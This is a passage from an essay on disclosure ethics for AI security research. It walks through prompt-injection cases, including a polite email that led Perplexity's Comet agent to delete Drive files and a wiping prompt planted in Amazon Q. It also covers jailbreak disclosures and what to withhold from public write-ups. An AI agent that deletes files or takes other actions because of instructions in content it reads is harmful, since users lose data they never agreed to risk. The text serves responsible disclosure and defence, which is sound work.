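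Pen Test Partners' account is also unclear about the fixes. Willing reports that the firm confirmed them before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. The firm published 194 days after the first report, more than twice the usual 90 days.

A critic who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argues in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because Donald had not shown access to another user's data or any unauthorized action. If a chatbot can only answer questions, bypassing its filter lets a user do little more than steer its answers. The critic agrees that the HTML fault needed fixing but rates its severity as low as long as it affects only the attacker's own window.

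That is a fair judgment of the severity, and Donald himself wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious". But that doesn't mean he should have gone further, since, as the critic notes, testing access to other users' chats would have been out of scope. With Eurostar's permission, the firm could have opened a conversation in each of two browsers and tried to make a harmless marker from the first appear in the second. It would have needed to use only those conversations' identifiers, because a guessed one such as "1" might have belonged to a customer.

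CERT/CC's *CVD in a nutshell* advises organizations to presume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw is probably benevolent. Eurostar would have lost nothing by presuming this. Researchers can protect themselves by keeping every message private and neutral, attaching the original report with its date, and presenting any publication date as a standing policy that applies to every vendor.

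### One flaw in several companies' products

The Eurostar case involved one company and one chatbot, but a prompt injection that works on a widely used model may affect dozens of products, and notifying all their owners is a lot of work for one researcher.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model. The researchers who found it began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defenses, other providers had declined to, and several had never answered despite repeated follow-ups. Publication that month was least useful to customers whose providers had already deployed defenses. It was riskiest for customers of the providers that had never answered, but waiting longer would probably not have produced a reply.

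A coordinator can take over the notifications, though it may not get more answers than the researcher would. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways to bypass models' safety rules that worked on several services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, 50 days after the first notifications and 17 days after notifying X. The record includes a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek.

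Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form to reduce the work of reporting a flaw that affects several developers. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, bounty platforms and coordinators. Researchers told them they often didn't know where to report such a flaw. The researchers usually filled in several forms, each with different questions, because recipients don't pass reports on by default.

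The open-source reporting system FLARE-AI has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. It produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download and submit or have the system send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face helped build it. The system is still an early demonstration, so it is not yet known whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

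CERT/CC recommends shorter secrecy periods when many vendors are involved, because the chance of a leak "grows dramatically" with each party added. If one company insists on publishing early, CERT/CC suggests moving everyone's publication date earlier or notifying that company later. Both options are usually better than leaving the company out.

A researcher who finds a deletion flaw can often report it to only a few parties. If the cause is one product's excessive permissions, only that product's owner can fix it. The developer of the underlying model needs the injected text for training, and the makers of similar products may need only a warning that an assistant shouldn't delete files while summarizing a stranger's document. The researcher should not test the text on those products without each owner's permission.

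### What to leave out of a public write-up

A fix doesn't always make it safe to publish everything. If the company only trained the model to ignore one injected text, a reworded version may still work. The same text may also work on products outside the company's control. In October, OpenAI proposed using AI models to look for ways around a patch and for related flaws, as part of a process for handling critical flaws in widely used software (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). After an AI feature's owner announces a fix, a researcher can ask permission to repeat the original test and try a few variants on decoys.

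While a flaw or a close variant still works, the public write-up should leave out:

- the exact injected text, and any screenshot that shows it
- wordings that failed, because they reveal what a filter catches
- the method of hiding the deletion from the user
- the names of other products that are still vulnerable
- the contents of any data that belonged to someone else

The published account can still include the product's name, the dates and the fact that text in a shared document made the assistant delete a file without asking. Readers also need to know how many runs succeeded, whether users could recover the file, and which setting protects them. These details help attackers a little. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and anyone who learns that an assistant follows instructions in shared documents can start experimenting. Some of that risk is unavoidable,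 because users can't protect themselves from a danger nobody has described.

Defenders may object that they need the details. Companies with similar products want to test them, filter makers want real examples, and independent researchers want to check the finding. Researchers have responded to this objection in quite different ways.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safety rules weaken over long conversations, withheld the prompts that had worked because exact copies could help attackers more than research, but other researchers can request them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) made its test procedure, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts public, and offers full transcripts in confidence to affected providers and peer reviewers. They can also receive a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the archive, which lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has altered the archive.

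*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), by contrast, published the malicious document and trigger prompts from an attack on agents' long-term memory so that anyone could reproduce the result exactly. The experiments ran in simulated companies with invented data, and earlier work had already described this kind of attack. No vendor received notice beforehand. An earlier version claimed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been notified, but the current version withdraws that claim as incorrect. Testing in a simulation protects people during the experiment, but text that works on a simulated agent may also work on a real one.

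For a deletion flaw, the better default is to publish one set of material and restrict access to another. The public set describes the route and the permission involved, which a company needs to know to check its own assistant. Its engineers can write a harmless test text themselves, and if they then add a confirmation step, the wording of the original attack hardly matters. Filter makers and people who doubt the result do need examples, and they can ask for the restricted set, although this favors people with known employers over independent researchers. A coordinator could decide who gets access more fairly than the person who found the flaw.

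The restriction should also end at some point. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details of a flaw. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless for ordinary software, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what changed. They can't do this with an assistant that runs only on a company's servers, so withholding the text protects users for longer. Once the assistant and the other known products can no longer delete without confirmation, the researcher has little reason to keep withholding the text.

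## When a destructive demonstration is justified

Permission, decoys and a careful report make a deletion test safer, but the researcher still has to decide whether to run it. Two cases from 2025 show why that decision matters. In one, a security company made an AI browser delete files from Google Drive. In the other, a hacker put an instruction to wipe computers into a coding assistant, and Amazon sent it out to users. Neither seems to have destroyed a stranger's data, but only the first is fairly easy to defend.

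### Comet and the Google Drive files

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has a built-in AI agent. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes an attack on it by Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. The user connects Comet to Gmail and Google Drive and allows it to read email, browse folders, and move, rename or delete files. The attacker sends a friendly email that looks like a colleague's request to tidy the Drive, partly by deleting files of certain types and files that aren't in any folder. When the user later asks Comet to check their email and complete their recent organization tasks, Comet finds the message and deletes the matching files without asking for confirmation.

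Rousseau's evidence, a screenshot of deleted files in Drive's trash, supports the claim that an outsider's email can make Comet delete files. Rousseau also calls the attack a "wiper" and compares it with the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malware destroyed data permanently, but users can normally restore files from Drive's trash for a limited time. Rousseau's term "zero-click" is true only in the sense that the user opens no link, because the attack still needs a request telling Comet to act on what it finds in the inbox.

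Press coverage made the result sound worse. The Hacker News wrote that the attack wipes a user's entire Drive and involves no prompt injection because the email is merely polite. Rousseau calls it prompt injection, which is a better description because an attacker wrote the instructions the agent followed.

Rousseau doesn't say whether the files belonged to a test account, how many Comet deleted, how often the attack failed, or whether anyone restored the files. The phrase "real user files" could mean a stranger's documents, but it more likely means ordinary files in an account Straiker controlled. Rousseau also doesn't mention telling Perplexity beforehand or any fix. Straiker may have handled all of this properly, but readers can't tell. Its commercial interest is a reason to want these details, but not to doubt that the deletion happened.

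### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds an AI assistant to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, published by 404 Media, first reported that a hacker had added a prompt telling the assistant to delete a user's files and cloud resources, and that Amazon had included it in a public release.

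Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates most of the events from public records of source code changes. The last two dates in the table come from Amazon Web Services (AWS) bulletins and are in US Pacific time. The others are in UTC.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | A user called lkmanka58 adds the prompt, and a separate change that inserts it into released versions |
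| 17 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, which contains the prompt |
| 18 | The project's maintainers reverse the change |
| 19 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0, about 31 hours after 1.84.0 |
| 23 | 404 Media publishes its story, and AWS posts a bulletin that evening |
| 25 | AWS revises the bulletin |

Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, instead reports that Amazon began investigating on July 23 and released the clean version the next day, but the change records are better evidence of the sequence.

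According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held an access token with more permissions than it should have had. The hacker used this token to change the extension's source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change. The hacker told 404 Media that they had only submitted a pull request and Amazon had then, in effect, given them administrator credentials. Zenity Labs searched for the pull request, which the hacker dated to late June, but found none from the hacker's account. The hacker may have used another account, so the explanation of the break-in remains incomplete.

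The hacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) quotes the hacker as adding that the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security.

### Why the payload failed

Amazon says the incident affected no customer resources, because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the official US record of the flaw, the unauthorized code did run on developers' computers when they started the extension. The error stopped only the code's call to the AI assistant, which kept the code from doing what it was written to do.

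Corey Quinn, who writes Last Week in AWS, objected that Amazon couldn't inspect its customers' computers and so couldn't know that nobody had lost data. Quinn wrote this before AWS explained the syntax error. The explanation makes Amazon's claim much more credible, since the same faulty command should fail on every machine, but the claim is still inferred from the code rather than confirmed by checking the computers.

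The hacker may have put the error there on purpose, but a broken wiping command is harmless only until somebody repairs it. A prompt that asks an assistant to create an empty file is safer because it does no harm even if it works. AWS warned that the code was still present in existing installations of 1.84.0 and told people to update any forked copies, which are versions others had built from the same source. A programmer tidying up one of those copies could have corrected the error without understanding what the code was for.

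A working version might have done a lot of damage. Zenity Labs found that the code would have started the assistant with every tool already approved and without asking the user anything. The model might still have refused to delete anything, but nobody seems to have tested this. SC Media puts the extension's installations at more than 964,000, but that is the total since launch and doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0.

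The hacker's access was also more dangerous than the prompt. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that it would have allowed the hacker to run real wiping commands without involving the AI, steal information, or keep a lasting presence on users' systems. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* that the hacker could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used these tools.

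An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits "safeguards" with preventing the damage. According to Amazon, an error in the attacker's code prevented it. A company that accepted the OECD summary might conclude that its protections had worked and leave them unchanged.

The defect also made the demonstration weaker as evidence. Amazon scored the flaw 5.1 out of 10, a medium rating, and rated the loss of integrity as low. That score may be fair for code that doesn't work, but it doesn't reflect what someone with the same access could have released. A harmless change with a written explanation of the access would have been stronger evidence.

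### Six criteria

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the ethics of medical and behavioral research to computing. It keeps three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, which guides US research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm, and weighing risks against benefits) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report, which is guidance rather than law. Its intended readers include independent researchers.

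The six criteria in the table apply these principles to destructive demonstrations. *The Menlo Report* doesn't set them out as a list.

| Criterion | Comet | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Probably the company's own account, but Rousseau doesn't say | None from Amazon or its users |
| Necessity | A deletion was relevant to the claim | A harmless change would have proved the access |
| Proportion | An unknown number of files | A wiping instruction sent to an unknown number of users |
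| Reversibility | The files were in the trash | Nobody could recall the code from users' computers |
| Risk to third parties | Low, unless the account had shared folders | Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 |
| Private notice | Rousseau mentions none | No account of the case mentions any |

**Consent** requires that people learn the risks, understand them, and agree freely. Under *The Menlo Report*, one person's agreement doesn't cover the rest of a group, and agreement to one use of data doesn't cover other uses. A service provider can sometimes consent for its customers if the risk is minimal and the researcher can't practicably ask each of them. Amazon could therefore have agreed to a test of its source code, but it could hardly have agreed on its customers' behalf to an attempt to wipe their computers.

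Under US rules, an ethics review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and the subjects are told about the research afterward where appropriate. The Amazon Q demonstration fails at least the first and third conditions. The hacker also acted on their own judgment, without a board's approval.

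A destructive test is **necessary** if no milder test would answer the same question. Rousseau's claim was about deletion, so deleting something was reasonable. Deleting several files was arguably reasonable too, because an agent that would delete one named file might refuse a vague instruction to delete whole categories of them. But ten decoy files of the right types would have been enough.

The hacker's first change to Amazon's code proved that they could alter it. Releasing a wiper to the public added nothing to that proof. The hacker could also have reported the flaw privately. According to a separate bulletin from AWS (2025), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the flaw in Amazon's build service through coordinated disclosure, and AWS discovered that the hacker had used it while investigating their report.

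**Proportion** means weighing the harm a test risks against the good it can do. *The Menlo Report* allows some risk, but counts only benefits to society, not those to the researcher. This is hard to apply in practice. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, note that researchers are under pressure to publish quickly and win grants, which can conflict with ethics. A security company has a similar incentive, since a dramatic demonstration attracts customers.

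The Amazon Q incident did some good, because it led AWS to strengthen its build service and the security company Wiz to begin an audit that found another serious flaw. However, the private report could have led to most of this, and the risk was large even if the hacker was confident that the code was broken. Suppose that 100,000 people had installed the version and the hacker was 99% sure it would fail everywhere. The expected number of computers on which it would try to delete files would still be 1,000.

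**Reversibility** depends on who can restore the data and whether they know they need to. If Rousseau used decoys, moving them to the trash was easy to undo. In the Amazon Q case, even the distribution was hard to reverse, because Amazon could withdraw the version from the marketplace but not from computers that already had it. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to plan for the worst plausible outcome and list the people to notify. The hacker had no list of the extension's users and no way to help them recover files.

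**Risk to third parties** is partly a matter of justice, because researchers should not put people at risk merely for their own convenience. Amazon's users had no part in its mistake and were at risk only because they had trusted an update. Rousseau warns that deletions can spread through shared folders and team drives. If the test account had such folders, the test carried the same risk.

*The Menlo Report* tolerates some risk to outsiders. In its example, a researcher studies malicious software by running it on a protected computer, although the software might escape and infect other computers. The researcher may accept that small risk after taking precautions, if the knowledge is worth it. This example doesn't justify the hacker's actions, because the hacker sent the code to outsiders on purpose.

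**Private notice** gives the owner time to protect users before attackers learn of a flaw. *The Menlo Report* notes that attackers may act on a published flaw faster than defenders can fix it. In the Comet case, whether Perplexity was told before publication may matter more than the deletion. Rousseau's article shows the attacker's email and discusses which phrases make an agent comply, so if Perplexity had not yet fixed the flaw, publication put Comet's users at more risk than the test did. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* describes a different Comet flaw, which researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, reported to Perplexity before publishing.

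### Good motives and authorized conduct

People often defend a demonstration by citing its motive. In March 2012, Egor Homakov found a flaw in GitHub that let him add files to projects he had no right to change. He used it to add a file to Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites. GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* says that he compromised three accounts, two of which appeared to be proofs of concept.

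GitHub suspended him for breaking its terms of service. GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) explained that the company's review had found no malicious intent, but that he had exploited the flaw without reporting it first. Two days earlier, he had reported another flaw privately, and GitHub had worked with him to fix it. GitHub restored his account after a public outcry, according to Silicon UK.

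GitHub was right to treat motive and permission as separate questions. A good motive is a reason for leniency, but it doesn't replace the authorization that the law and a program's rules require. Motive is also hard to verify. The Amazon Q hacker may have meant to warn people, but Zenity Labs found that the hacker's change ran only in production builds, apparently to avoid detection in tests, and reused the description of a legitimate change. Someone might do this either to test whether Amazon would notice or to get the wiper to users.

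When researchers believe the public interest conflicts with the law, *The Menlo Report* asks them to have a defensible reason and to accept responsibility for the consequences. Homakov acted under a name GitHub could trace, and temporarily lost access to his account. The Amazon Q hacker used an alias, so any user who had lost files would have had nobody to hold responsible.

Wiz's audit of Amazon's build service is a better, though imperfect, model. *CodeBreach* describes how Wiz's researchers gained administrator rights over the source code of a toolkit used in the AWS management console. They could have inserted code into a future release, but they stopped and reported the flaw on August 25, 2025. AWS fixed the central fault two days later, and Wiz published on January 15, 2026. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), AWS confirms that the researchers introduced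 no inappropriate code and thanks them.

Neither Wiz nor AWS mentions advance permission for the test. AWS's vulnerability disclosure program may have covered it, but an owner's thanks afterward are not authorization. Wiz's researchers obtained real credentials that also gave them access to three private repositories. They were right to stop there, and arguably could have stopped sooner, once they held credentials that could change the code.

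### Arguments for harsher proofs

The best-supported argument for a harsher demonstration is that system owners dismiss mild reports, and a researcher who has been ignored may well conclude that only damage gets attention. Eurostar overlooked an email about its chatbot, and a reviewer closed Uzonyi's first report about ChatGPT as not reproducible. Homakov wrote that he turned to GitHub after the Rails developers had ignored him.

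A more destructive demonstration doesn't reliably get a better response from the vendor, though. In November 2025 the security company SquareX announced that a hidden feature in Comet could let an attacker run commands on a user's device. According to Particle News' *Perplexity quietly disables hidden Comet API*, the demonstration ran the ransomware WannaCry. Perplexity still rejected the finding. TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* reports that Perplexity said it had received a link to a document it couldn't open, and that SquareX never answered its request for access. SquareX said it had received no response to its submission through Perplexity's disclosure program, a disagreement that more destructive malware would not have resolved.

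Sometimes the owner accepts that an attack works but doesn't consider the behavior a flaw. The Hacker News describes an attack, reported by another security company, Cato Networks, that hides instructions for an AI browser in the last part of a web address. Perplexity and Microsoft released patches, but Google classified the behavior as intended and declined to fix it. Demonstrating a deletion might have made Google take the report more seriously, but the disagreement was about what the browser should do, not whether the attack worked.

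Homakov's demonstration suggests that damage isn't needed to get attention. He added a file and destroyed nothing, and GitHub released a fix the same morning. GitHub probably acted quickly because he had changed a famous project without permission. That is a poor precedent, but he could have wiped the project's history and chose not to.

Another argument is that attackers show no restraint, so a restrained test understates the danger. This is a good reason to describe the worst case in the report, and sometimes a reason to delete more decoys. For example, Rousseau recommends alerts for unusual patterns of deletion. Deleting one file wouldn't test such an alert, so a researcher may have to delete several hundred decoys, in an account that contains nothing else.

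The hardest objection to answer is that tests on decoys may miss real effects. A new account has no shared drives, no long-standing links between records and no colleagues who would notice a missing file. An agent may also treat a folder of invented notes differently from ten years of somebody's work. Rousseau warns of one such effect, involving team drives, but the article reports no test of it.

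Some effects depend on how people behave, and the Amazon Q hacker claimed to be testing one such effect. Amazon did badly on that test. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that AWS seems to have removed the prompt and changed its rules for outside contributions on July 18, five days before the story came out. In its first bulletin, on the evening of the story, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" a modification and that the issue had not affected end users, according to a copy of the original wording. AWS acknowledged only in the revised version that Amazon had distributed the code. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* concludes that AWS failed the test, and notes that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers.

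This is the best point in the hacker's favor, but an ordinary private report can also reveal how open a company is. On July 5, 2025, the security blog Embrace The Red reported a prompt injection flaw in the same extension to AWS. Its post *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* complains that AWS had no public bug bounty and that finding out where to send the report took some effort. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the company released a fix on July 17, the same day it released the wiping prompt. The bulletin describing that fix appeared 82 days later, on October 7, and responded to posts the blog had already published. The private report therefore led to a fix in 12 days and showed that AWS was slow to inform its customers, without putting anyone's files at risk.

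### Alternatives and their limits

An owner can answer many of these objections by supplying a test copy of the product that includes shared drives, invented colleagues and the usual monitoring. Perplexity has cooperated with outside testers before. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the firm's tests of Perplexity's Comet browser, including an attack that made the agent collect a user's email and send it to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead says the work helped the company close gaps before launch.

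Outsiders found further flaws in Comet after a test arranged with its owner, so such a test doesn't guarantee that a product is safe. The owner decides what the test copy contains and may leave out embarrassing parts. Uninvited researchers may not get a copy at all. Testing on a copy also can't show whether a company will be honest with its customers after a real incident.

A witnessed test needs less preparation. The researcher runs the attack on decoys while one of the owner's engineers watches the account and the server logs. This can settle whether the deletion happened and whether the researcher faked the evidence. It doesn't settle whether the behavior is a flaw, which Google disputed in the case of the web address attack. The owner must also be willing to attend.

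The product may also change before the appointment. SquareX said that Perplexity silently updated Comet after the demonstration, and that the proof then stopped working. SquareX cited three outside researchers who had replicated the attack. Such witnesses are valuable when the owner won't attend, but the researcher usually chooses them, and each one learns how to carry out an attack that may still work.

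If the owner doesn't reply or rejects the evidence, the researcher can take the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. But a coordinator can't force a company to fix a flaw or allow a test, and it may not get an answer either. Meanwhile, users remain exposed. That risk may justify a public warning, but not a test on those users, because the owner's silence doesn't mean the users have agreed to lose their files.

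If the product's owner won't cooperate, a customer can sometimes consent instead. If the product's rules allow the test, a business could copy one department's shared drive into a separate tenant, confirm that its own backup works, and let a researcher attack the copy. This is much closer to real conditions than thirty decoys in a new account. But the business can consent only to the loss of its own files, so it would first have to remove its employees' private documents and any folders that clients have shared with it. Without those shared folders, the test may miss the most serious effects.
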